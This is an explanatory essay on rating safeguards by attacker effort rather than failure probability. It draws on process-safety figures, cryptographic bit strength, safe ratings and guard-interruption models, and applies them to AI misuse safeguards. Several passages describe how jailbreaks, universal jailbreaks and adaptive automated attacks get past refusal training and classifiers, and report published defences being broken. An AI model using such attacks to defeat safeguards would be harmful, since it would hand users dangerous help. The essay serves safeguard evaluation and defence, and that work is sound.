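# Measuring AI safeguard strength by attacker effort rather than failure probability

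## Why protection against attackers is rated by effort

Attacker effort is the time, money, expertise, equipment and access someone needs to defeat a protection. Security engineers use it to rate locks, safes, ciphers and tamper-resistant chips. Engineers who protect factories against accidents instead use the probability that a protective device fails when it is needed. Either measure could be applied to a newer kind of protection, the misuse safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help from AI models, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computers. Researchers who test these safeguards have mostly measured how often attacks succeed, which is a failure rate. Whether effort would be a better measure depends on what each measure means and how it is obtained.

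### Failure on demand

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. It stays shut for nearly all of its life, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective device does not work when it is needed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses 0.01 for a relief valve, or one failure in a hundred emergencies, in its 2001 book on layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a method for judging whether a plant has enough protection. This is a round number for screening, and the values that the institute collected from literature and industry range from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

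In its guidance page *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the measure only for systems that must act no more than once a year, and counts failures per hour for those that act more often. HSE also assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action on 1 demand in 10, and accepts no figure better than 1 in 100, even where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

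These numbers depend on more than the hardware. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) report that several companies checked their relief valves and found that they failed on demand with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. But the same pipe often has block valves upstream or downstream, and the probability that someone had left one of those shut, with a "sealed open" tag still on it, was about 0.01 to 0.04. The committee that wrote the industry's later guideline therefore told sites to assume a failure probability of 0.1 for such an arrangement until an independent audit put the error rate below 0.005 or the site installed something more reliable.

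So the figure describes a particular plant and its habits, but the plant can still measure it by removing valves, testing them and keeping records. Last year's count is a fair guide to next year's, because the causes of rising pressure are unrelated to which valve is stuck.

LOPA multiplies such figures. If a relief valve fails 1 time in 100, and an operator who should have caught the problem earlier fails 1 time in 10, both fail together 1 time in 1,000. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through a fuller example, modelled on the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed. Staff connect the wrong tank in 1 filling out of 200. With 50 fillings a year, that makes 0.25 errors a year, or one possible overflow every four years. Three layers of protection can prevent it: a high-level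 alarm answered by an operator, a level check by a second operator, and an automatic shut-off. Each fails 1 time in 10, so all three fail together 1 time in 1,000, which reduces the expected frequency of an overflow to once in 4,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of whatever started the trouble. Chambers gives an exception in the same table. When the fault lies in the tank's own level gauge, the alarm is useless because it reads that gauge, so it gets no credit and the combined figure for the layers rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Bridges and colleagues write that without independence, analysts cannot use LOPA at all and have to draw up a fault tree or an event tree instead.

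### A demand that somebody chooses

The probability calculation no longer holds when someone is trying to cause the overflow. An attacker chooses which situations the device faces, so a device that copes with 999 out of 1,000 will face the one it can't handle. After a failure, the attacker can try again as often as time and money allow, using each refusal as a hint about what to change. Once an attempt works, the attacker repeats it, and the device fails every time. Layers of protection also stop being independent, because the attacker plans for all of them together and looks for a weakness they share. Layered AI safeguards therefore need their own analysis.

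In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on design principles for secure computers, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) did not count a mechanism as protection if a user could deliberately bypass it. They granted that careful design can make an accidental bypass as improbable as anyone likes, and that such mechanisms are often essential against mistakes. But they thought these mechanisms had little value against a systematic attack by another user, so a very low failure probability was not evidence of security.

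A small calculation gives the size of the gap. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of an AI model, and the filter misses 1 harmful attempt in 1,000. If it faced one attempt a year, as a relief valve might, it would take a thousand years for the chance of at least one miss to reach 63%. Now let an attacker make 1,000 different attempts, each with its own independent 1-in-1,000 chance. The probability that at least one gets through is the same:

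1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A thousand tries cost $10 at one cent each and take under 17 minutes at one per second. The attacker can then reuse the winning prompt. If it keeps working, a hundred harmful answers cost about $11, because the search that produces the first answer costs $10 and each of the other 99 costs one cent. If each answer needed a new search, the hundred would cost around $1,000.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which could make the estimated effort too low or too high. Similar prompts tend to fail together, so a thousand of them are less likely to include a success than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from refusals needs fewer than a thousand. The provider may also notice 999 blocked requests from one account and close it before any succeed. Even with these corrections, 0.001 doesn't describe the filter's strength without knowing what a try costs,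 how many tries the attacker can make and what happens after a success. If the filter missed 1 attempt in a million, the same calculation would give a cost of $10,000 instead of $10, which would deter a casual attacker but probably not a well-funded group.

### Work factor

The older security term for this kind of estimate is work factor, the effort needed to defeat a mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder adopted it from analysts of physical security and stated it as a rule: "Compare the cost of circumventing the mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker."

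Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may well be enough against an attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, since trying them all at five seconds a guess would take 26 days of nonstop typing. An attacker with a large computer that tries a million passwords a second would need less than half a second. It therefore only makes sense to call the password strong or weak relative to a particular attacker. Cryptographers also measure strength by the number of operations an attack takes, though they state that number in bits.

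Saltzer and Schroeder then warned that the principle applies "only imperfectly" to computers. An attacker can find a password by patiently searching a known list, but many other mechanisms, if built correctly, may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack. The attacker must instead wait for a hardware fault or search for an implementation error, and they wrote that reliable estimates of how long the wait or search will last are very difficult to make. They knew such errors existed because penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to.

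This warning matters a great deal for AI. Nobody knows how many of the prompts someone might send to a model would get past a safeguard, or how close together those prompts lie, whereas exactly one of the 456,976 possible passwords works. Attacking the safeguard is much more like hunting for a programmer's mistake than like guessing a password, so its work factor has to come from watching people and programs try to break it.

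Engineers use attacker effort to rate protection even where they cannot calculate that effort. *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, from the industrial-engineering site PERA, lists the grades for factory control systems. Level 1 protects against casual or coincidental violation. Level 2 protects against intentional attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 is for attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control. Level 4 is for attackers with the same means and skills, but with extended resources and high motivation. A chemical plant can therefore have a failure probability for its relief valves and an attacker grade for the network that controls them. The grades are coarse because they describe the type of attacker but not how long that attacker would need.

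### The effort-success curve

Failure rates and work factors both come from the effort-success curve, F(c), which is the probability that a given kind of attacker succeeds after spending effort c, measured in dollars for instance. For the filter that misses 1 attempt in 1,000 and costs the attacker a cent per try, a dollar buys 100 tries, so F(c) = 1 − 0.999^(100c).

| Spent | Tries | Chance of at least one miss |
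|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1 | 0.1% |
| $1 | 100 | 9.5% |
| $6.93 | 693 | 50% |
| $10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| $46 | about 4,600 | 99% |

A failure rate is the probability that an attack succeeds at a given level of effort. The filter's 0.1% is the top line of the table, the value of F at the cost of a single try. A work factor is the effort needed to reach a chosen probability of success, which here is $6.93 for an even chance and $46 for near certainty. Both measures are correct, but each figure gives only one point on the curve.

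The omission matters because curves differ in shape, so one point does not determine the rest. For the four-letter password, the curve is a straight line, since trying half the list gives a 50% chance of success. For a hidden flaw that an expert needs about a week to find, the curve stays close to zero for days and then climbs steeply. A tester who stopped after an hour would record a failure rate of zero and learn almost nothing about the following week. Some curves flatten out below 100% because the attacker's one method works on some targets and never on others.

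The curve also depends on the kind of attacker, and an expert's rises sooner than a novice's on the same safeguard. Publishing a successful prompt changes the curve for everybody, because someone who reads it on a forum is nearly certain to succeed for a cent, however much its discoverer spent. Any statement of a safeguard's work factor therefore needs to specify at least the kind of attacker, the probability of success and the date.

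### The safeguards on AI models

People use AI models in two ways. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users send it text, called prompts, through an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced, and run or retrain the model themselves.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, defines misuse safeguards in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* as technical interventions that developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a system. A companion post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sorts them into three groups. One group, system safeguards, acts on people who already have access. These safeguards include refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. They also include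 classifiers, separate programs that check and can block what the user sends (input classifiers) or what the model writes back (output classifiers).

Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep an attacker off the system altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. Monitoring helps with both, because staff or programs that check usage for signs of abuse the filters missed can find accounts to ban and weaknesses to fix.

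Most of these safeguards work only when a provider controls access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no account that can be banned and can leave out any classifier that came with it. The model will still refuse some requests until the user retrains it to comply.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its misuse safeguards. Some work for a single question. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". It is the worst case of the reusable prompt in the filter example, because an attacker who has found it has already done the work for most of the questions that follow. Developers use red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute advises developers to say which attackers they have in mind when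 they state what a safeguard must achieve, and to repeat the assessment regularly after release, as new jailbreaks appear.

Red teams usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. The filter above has an attack success rate of 0.1% when counted by attempts, but 63% when counted by requests with 1,000 tries allowed at each. The rate depends just as much on the strength of the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 published defences whose designers had originally reported failure rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

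Ehghaghi and colleagues object that the attack success rate ignores effort. If one model fails on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores both at 100%. They propose what is in effect an effort-success curve, which they derive explicitly from the work factor of classical security. They ran three kinds of automated attack on ten small open-weight models and added up the computing operations that each attack used. Then they plotted the share of harmful requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computation used per request. From the curve they read the success rate after ten steps and the computation needed to reach a success rate of 50%.

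The two measures can give quite different impressions. The team compared a model of 0.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion from the same family. Under an attack that uses ready-made prompt templates and needs little computing, the success rate after ten steps fell only from 99% for the small model to 94% for the large one, while the computing needed to reach 50% rose by a factor of 2.8. Under an attack that needs far more computing and access to the model's parameters, the success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the computing needed rose about twentyfold. An attacker with a choice would use the templates, so the twentyfold increase protects less than it seems to.

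The curves for two models can also cross, so that their ranking depends on the attacker's budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a model with a version of it that had received extra safety training, using an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompts. The original resisted better at low budgets but worse at higher ones, which a test at a single budget would not have shown. In another experiment, they prepared attacks on a small model and tried them on a larger one from a different generation. The success rate climbed quickly to about 15%, and more computing did not raise it further, so the computing needed to reach 50% was calculated as infinite.

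That infinity holds for one attack with at most ten steps. The team did not test attacks designed around a particular defence, which they expect would need less computing. Computing is also only one part of attacker effort. The team did not count the hours a skilled person spends devising the attack, which may be most of the effort for a safeguard that nobody has yet broken.

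## Cryptographic strength in bits, and how it erodes

Cryptographers measure attacker effort more exactly than anyone else in security. A cipher has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations, where an operation is a small fixed step such as testing one key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The four-letter password with 456,976 possibilities has just under 19 bits, while a standard modern cipher has 128.

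To convert bits into time and money, we have to assume a particular machine. Suppose it tests a trillion keys a second and rents for $10 an hour. The table gives the cost of testing every key, though on average an attacker finds the right one halfway through.

| Security | Keys to test | One machine | A million machines | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours | 0.07 seconds | $200 |
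| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years | 14 days | $3.4 billion |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10³³ | 160 trillion years | 160 million years | $1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁹ years | 11 trillion years | $9 × 10²³ |

Adding machines shortens an attack but doesn't lower its total cost, so cost is a better guide than time to who could afford it. Almost anyone could pay to break 56-bit security, and a large government could pay to break 80-bit security. Breaking 112-bit security would cost more than 100,000 times the world's yearly economic output.

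### Effort and probability in one number

An attacker may not need certain success, so cryptographers consider both an attack's effort and its chance of success. In this approach, called concrete security, an attack that takes t operations and succeeds with probability e counts as about log₂(t/e) bits. A system has n bits of security if every attack counts as at least n bits.

For a 128-bit cipher, testing one key takes one operation and succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the ratio of effort to success probability is 2¹²⁸, or 128 bits. Testing 2¹⁰⁰ keys succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁸, which gives the same ratio. Because the chance of success is proportional to effort, the effort-success curve is a straight line that can be described by one number.

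If an operation means one prompt, the same formula gives about ten bits for the filter that misses 1 harmful prompt in 1,000. A single try gives log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 10.0, and the 693 tries needed for an even chance of success give log₂(693/0.5) ≈ 10.4. The two figures are close only because tries in the example are assumed to be independent.

The definition covers every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. But cryptographers can only assess the attacks they know about, so each bit count reflects what was known when it was calculated.

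### Why RSA-2048 has 112 bits

RSA is a method of encryption and digital signing that dates from the 1970s. Its public key contains a number made by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key. In RSA-2048 the number is 2,048 bits long. An attacker doesn't have to try 2²⁰⁴⁸ possibilities, because factoring algorithms exploit the structure of whole numbers. The best one known for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, takes roughly this many steps to factor a number N:

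exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

For a 2,048-bit number this comes to about 2¹¹⁷. The formula leaves out a correction that nobody knows exactly, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's cryptographic standards, subtracts a constant in its guidance for certifying cryptographic products. That puts RSA-1024 at 80 bits, RSA-2048 at 110 and RSA-3072 at 132. In its key-management guideline, SP 800-57, NIST rounds such figures to match the strengths of common ciphers:

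| Security | Cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | Two-key triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160 bits |
| 112 bits | Three-key triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384 bits |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits |

Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs as RSA with different mathematics. The best published attack on a well-chosen curve takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit key has about 128 bits of security.

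Key length can overstate the strength of ciphers too. Encrypting a message twice with two separate 56-bit keys gives about 57 bits of security rather than 112, because an attacker with enough memory can work forwards from the message and backwards from the ciphertext, looking for a match in the middle.

### Faster hardware

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with its 56-bit key, in 1977. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so a full search would have taken around nine days, but the group was lucky and found the key in about a quarter of that time.

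DES still had 56 bits of strength against plain key search. Cryptographers had found cleverer attacks, but these needed impractical amounts of the victim's data. The price of an operation, however, had fallen. This kind of erosion is slow enough to plan for, since attackers gain only half a bit a year if computing halves in price every two years. NIST nevertheless withdrew DES only in 2005, seven years after the public demonstration.

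### Better algorithms

SHA-1 is a hash function from 1995, a procedure that condenses a file into a short fingerprint. If a forger can create a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one will also be valid for the other. SHA-1's fingerprints are 160 bits long, but a brute-force search for a collision needs only about 2⁸⁰ computations because any matching pair will do.

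In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method for finding a collision with about 2⁶⁹ computations. In February 2017 researchers at Google and at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, produced an actual collision with about 2⁶³ computations. They used around 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor (GPU) time. Three years later Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin made a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the forger chooses how both files begin, for about $75,000 in rented GPUs.

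Mathematical advances had thus removed 17 bits in 22 years, cutting the computation needed for an attack by a factor of about 130,000, in addition to any gains from faster hardware. Defenders had twelve years of warning between the first serious shortcut and the first collision, and browser makers took almost all of that time to stop accepting SHA-1 certificates.

### One computation, many victims

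A bit count normally describes an attack on one target. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers agree on a secret over an open line using a large prime number, which can be public. Many servers used the same few primes. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues, who named their attack Logjam, pointed out that most of the attacker's work depends on the prime and not on the individual connection. After about a week of computing on a widely used 512-bit prime, they could break connections that relied on it in about a minute each.

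They also estimated that a machine that could process one 1,024-bit prime a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which a national intelligence agency could afford. Processing the most common prime would have let an attacker decrypt connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites.

If preparation costs P and each further break costs m, breaking n connections costs P/n + m per connection. A $300 million preparation comes to $300 per connection for a million connections and 30 cents for a billion, before adding the small cost of each break. A reusable jailbreak has the same cost structure.

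### Collapse

SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to withstand a quantum computer large enough to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, if anyone built one. The idea behind it dated from 2011. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for such "post-quantum" methods. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

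This was the smallest key size that the designers had proposed, and they had meant it to be as strong as AES-128. An hour on one core at 3 gigahertz is about 2⁴³ clock cycles. The attack also broke the largest proposed key size in less than a day. It used a theorem published in 1997, before SIKE existed, but in eleven years no one who looked at the scheme had made the connection.

### Margins and retirement dates

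Designers allow for erosion by choosing more strength than they need today. The margin depends on how long a secret has to last, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) mentions secrets that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep for 75 years or more. At half a bit a year, attackers would gain 37.5 bits over 75 years. On the rented machine above, a 112-bit search would then cost about $74 million, and a 128-bit search nearly $5 trillion. Prices may not keep halving steadily for that long, but the example shows why 112 bits is too little for a list of spies, even though it is enough for a shopping order, which only has to stay secret for a short time.

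Ciphers have a second margin in their structure. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and published attacks that greatly outperform key search reach only seven. Cryptanalysts can therefore publicly make progress on weakened versions for years before the full cipher is in danger.

NIST also sets retirement dates in advance. It stopped allowing 80-bit protection for new data after 2013 and planned to accept 112 bits through 2030. Quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic curves at any practical key size. NIST's dates are 2030 for discouraging the use of both and 2035 for forbidding it, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors factoring records.

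None of this helps against a collapse like SIKE's. The defence there is to combine two methods that rest on different mathematics, so that the attacker has to break both, and to build systems that let their owners replace algorithms quickly.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

AI models have reduced the effort needed to discover attacks, which is separate from the effort needed to carry them out. HAWK was an experimental post-quantum signature scheme from a team that included researchers at Leiden University and CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK found with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical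 flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

Halving a scheme's bit count reduces the attacker's work by much more than half. A drop from 128 bits to 64 reduces it by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), Claude took about 60 hours and $100,000 of usage to develop and check the attack on HAWK, while people mostly managed the project and verified computations. A bit count doesn't include the cost of discovering an attack, which in this case was less than a specialist's annual salary in many countries. HAWK's rating had assumed that nobody would find a better attack.

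The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the announcement. Qtonic Quantum notes that they had known about the attack since June, which gave them weeks to check it. HAWK had been open to public cryptanalysis since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. Anthropic's second result sped up an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, or about 8 to 10 bits. This slightly reduced the structural margin but did not change full AES's rating.

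The RSA records of 2026 came more from engineering. The previous record, set in 2020, was an 829-bit number. On 3 September Eric Lu announced the factorization of RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude, which adapted existing software to run on GPUs. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $530,000, though Weis used idle machines (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

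A formula for the work the sieve requires lets us extrapolate from these records to larger keys. It puts RSA-1024 at about 30 times harder than RSA-896, which suggests some 900 GPU-years and $16 million. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found even cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys in November. NIST's 2013 cut-off for such keys therefore came early enough. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896, which would mean about a trillion GPU-years.

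Another discovery did not reduce the effort a practical attack requires. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for problems of the kind that underlie NIST's main post-quantum standards. It is much faster than earlier algorithms on large enough problems, because the number of operations it needs grows more slowly with problem size. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, estimated that at the sizes in use the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Known attacks need far fewer, so the standards' security ratings did not change. The group still expects the algorithm to improve and recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

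On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, because AI companies had reported discoveries that affect systems now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat, but they now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

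The NSA told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, including the very common P-256, while still accepting larger curves and RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from this that the 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, since the agency's older guidance already specified the same larger curves and RSA keys. Security technologist Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 had been broken. But he cautioned, according to Martin (2026) in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, that cryptographers call a system broken once it is weaker than designed, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to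 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

RSA may also be at risk. SMBlog takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the warning covers both RSA and elliptic curves, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

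NIST's table rates P-256 at 128 bits, which is therefore probably too high. Nobody outside a small group can give a better number, because no public paper describes the attack, as int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) points out. A rating based on the best published attack is too high whenever someone has a better attack and keeps it private.

### Bits of jailbreak resistance

If a developer advertised the ten bits calculated for the filter as its strength, readers would expect the figure to mean what it means for a cipher, but today it could not. A logarithmic scale would still be convenient, because the effort needed to get past AI safeguards ranges from copying a prompt for one cent to weeks of expert work.

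RSA-896 is an exactly stated problem, and anyone can check Weis's solution by multiplying the two factors. Whether a model's answer amounts to dangerous help is a matter of judgement, so a stricter grader would find fewer successes in the same transcripts and report more bits. A provider can also change a hosted model or its filters at any time, often without publishing what changed, whereas a cipher's specification stays the same for decades and only its key is secret.

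Safeguards also lack a best known attack whose required effort follows a formula. Cryptographers can estimate the work needed to factor a 2,048-bit number from the work needed to factor an 896-bit one, but no such rule connects the effort of jailbreaking one model to the effort of jailbreaking the next. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two related models and found that the larger was 1.5 bits stronger than the smaller against prompt templates, but 4.3 bits stronger against the heavier attack. Developers also have no setting like key length, which can be increased to double the attacker's work with almost no burden on legitimate users.

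Surviving public attack is also evidence of a scheme's strength. According to SMBlog, mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, and RSA has been a target for almost fifty. But SIKE was broken after eleven years and HAWK after four, so even several years of open scrutiny are weak evidence. Many AI safeguards are only months old, and much of their testing is done under contract. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, and those failures resemble the sudden break of SIKE much more than the gradual weakening of DES.

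The formula log₂(t/e) also requires all effort to be measured in one unit, which for a cipher is computation. A jailbreak takes some mixture of prompts, computation, accounts and skilled hours, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. The ten-bit filter has ten bits against someone who sends independent prompts at random, but close to zero against someone who has read a working prompt on a forum. If the tester counts only prompts, an expert who spends a week finding that prompt and then sends it once would also appear to face zero bits.

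Developers can still adopt the reporting habits behind the bit count. Cryptographers describe the best attack they know, state the resources it needs and its probability of success, and date the claim. For cryptography, CIRG asks AI companies to also publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. Readers would learn more from the same record for a misuse safeguard, with effort given in hours and dollars, than from a bit count.

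## Delay, detection and response, from safes to account bans

Cryptographers want 128 bits of security because an attacker can copy an encrypted message and work on it in private for decades. A burglar has to work at the safe itself and may be caught, so the best commercial safes in the United States are rated for only 15, 30 or 60 minutes. Blaze (2004) writes in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that these ratings may seem "disturbingly weak at first blush". Whether they are long enough depends on how soon an alarm goes off and guards arrive. An AI company that monitors its model for misuse and bans accounts relies on the same combination of delay, detection and response.

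### Minutes against a stated set of tools

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates safes by having engineers attack them. Each class in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) combines a time with a set of tools and the surfaces that the engineers may attack. These are five of the classes:

| Class | Means of attack | Minutes | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
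| TL-15 | Tools | 15 | Door and front |
| TL-30 | Tools | 30 | Door and front |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torch | 30 | Door and front |
| TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torch | 60 | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torch and explosives | 60 | Door and body |

Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* lists common mechanical and electrical hand tools for the TL-15 test. The safe fails if the engineers open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through it. The TL-30 test doubles the time and adds abrasive cutting wheels and power saws, according to another retailer, Safe and Vault Store. The minutes are net working time, so the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe. The engineers also have the blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

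These conditions favour the attacker, and a real burglary usually takes longer. Blaze writes that a container the US government rates at zero minutes against forced entry may take an hour or more to open in the field. But a burglar may also open a safe faster than its rating, by using tools that the rating class leaves out or a technique that nobody knew at the time of the test.

Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, quotes a researcher named Omo, who had found a way to open what seemed to be almost any Securam Prologic electronic safe lock without special hardware. According to the abstract of a talk on the research, *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, some Securam locks open in seconds, and the speakers promised to defeat UL-certified high-security models on stage. The certification covers only the lock, but a burglar who can open the lock doesn't need to cut through the steel around it.

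One safe can have different ratings for different types of attack. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires a safe for certain controlled drugs to withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry (which leaves no trace) and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. A safe that weighs less than 750 pounds must be bolted or cemented in place. Depending on the drugs and the quantity, the safe may also need an alarm that directly signals a protection company or the police.

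A ten-minute requirement is sensible because there is an alarm. Blaze explains that a safe that resists drilling for 30 minutes is secure as long as guards and sensors prevent anyone from spending longer than that alone with it and a drill. In an unguarded building left empty for a 60-hour weekend, the same safe would only add half an hour to the burglar's job.

### Interrupting an attack in time

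In the 1970s Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, turned this reasoning into a calculation for guarded sites. The method, Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), estimates the probability that guards reach an intruder before the intruder finishes. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented the method, which engineers could run on a programmable pocket calculator. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection, explains that to succeed, the guards must receive the alarm while they still have time to respond.

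A sensor is therefore useful only if the delay remaining after it trips exceeds the response time. The last sensor on the intruder's route that meets this condition is the critical detection point. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, calculates the probability of interruption from the detection probabilities P₁ to P_K of the K sensors that are early enough:

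P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P_K)

Suppose an intruder has to cross three barriers to reach a vault and then needs three minutes inside. Each barrier has a sensor that either trips when the intruder starts to cross it or doesn't trip at all. The delays fit the examples in Unified Facilities Criteria's *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military standard, and the detection probabilities are illustrative.

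| Barrier | Chance of detection | Delay | Time left when the sensor trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and yard | 50% | 0.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Outer door | 80% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Vault door | 90% | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |

If the guards need eight minutes, the outer door is the critical detection point. The probability of interruption is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%, and the vault door's sensor, though the best of the three, doesn't raise it because it triggers too late. If the guards need only six minutes, that sensor also gives them enough time, and the probability rises to 99%. Strengthening the vault door by two minutes would achieve the same 99% with an eight-minute response, since its sensor would then leave the guards nine minutes. Two extra minutes at the fence would not change the probability, because the fence sensor already gives the guards enough time.

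Without sensors on the fence and the outer door, the intruder still needs nine and a half minutes, but the probability of interruption is zero. The IAEA says that "only delay that occurs after the first detection" helps the response. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) says in training slides, "There is no delay without detection", and doesn't count an alarm as detection until an operator has assessed it.

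Placing good sensors where they detect intruders too late is a realistic design fault. Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, works through a facility with two alarmed doors, each 97% likely to detect an intruder. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, but when the first door alarm can sound, the intruder needs only 3.6 more minutes to finish. The only sensor early enough is a camera that detects 30% of intruders, and the alarm message gets through 90% of the time. If all times matched their averages, the guards would interrupt 27% of attempts.

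Real times vary, so EASI also takes a standard deviation for each one. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise about sabotage at a reactor, the intruder has 164 seconds of work left at the critical detection point and the guards need 146 seconds to respond, a margin of 18 seconds. With a 97% chance that the alarm message gets through, the simple formula gives a 78% chance of interrupting the intruder. EASI gives 54%, because the guards' arrival time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds and they often arrive too late. Cutting their average response to 90 seconds raises the figure to 88%, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 99%.

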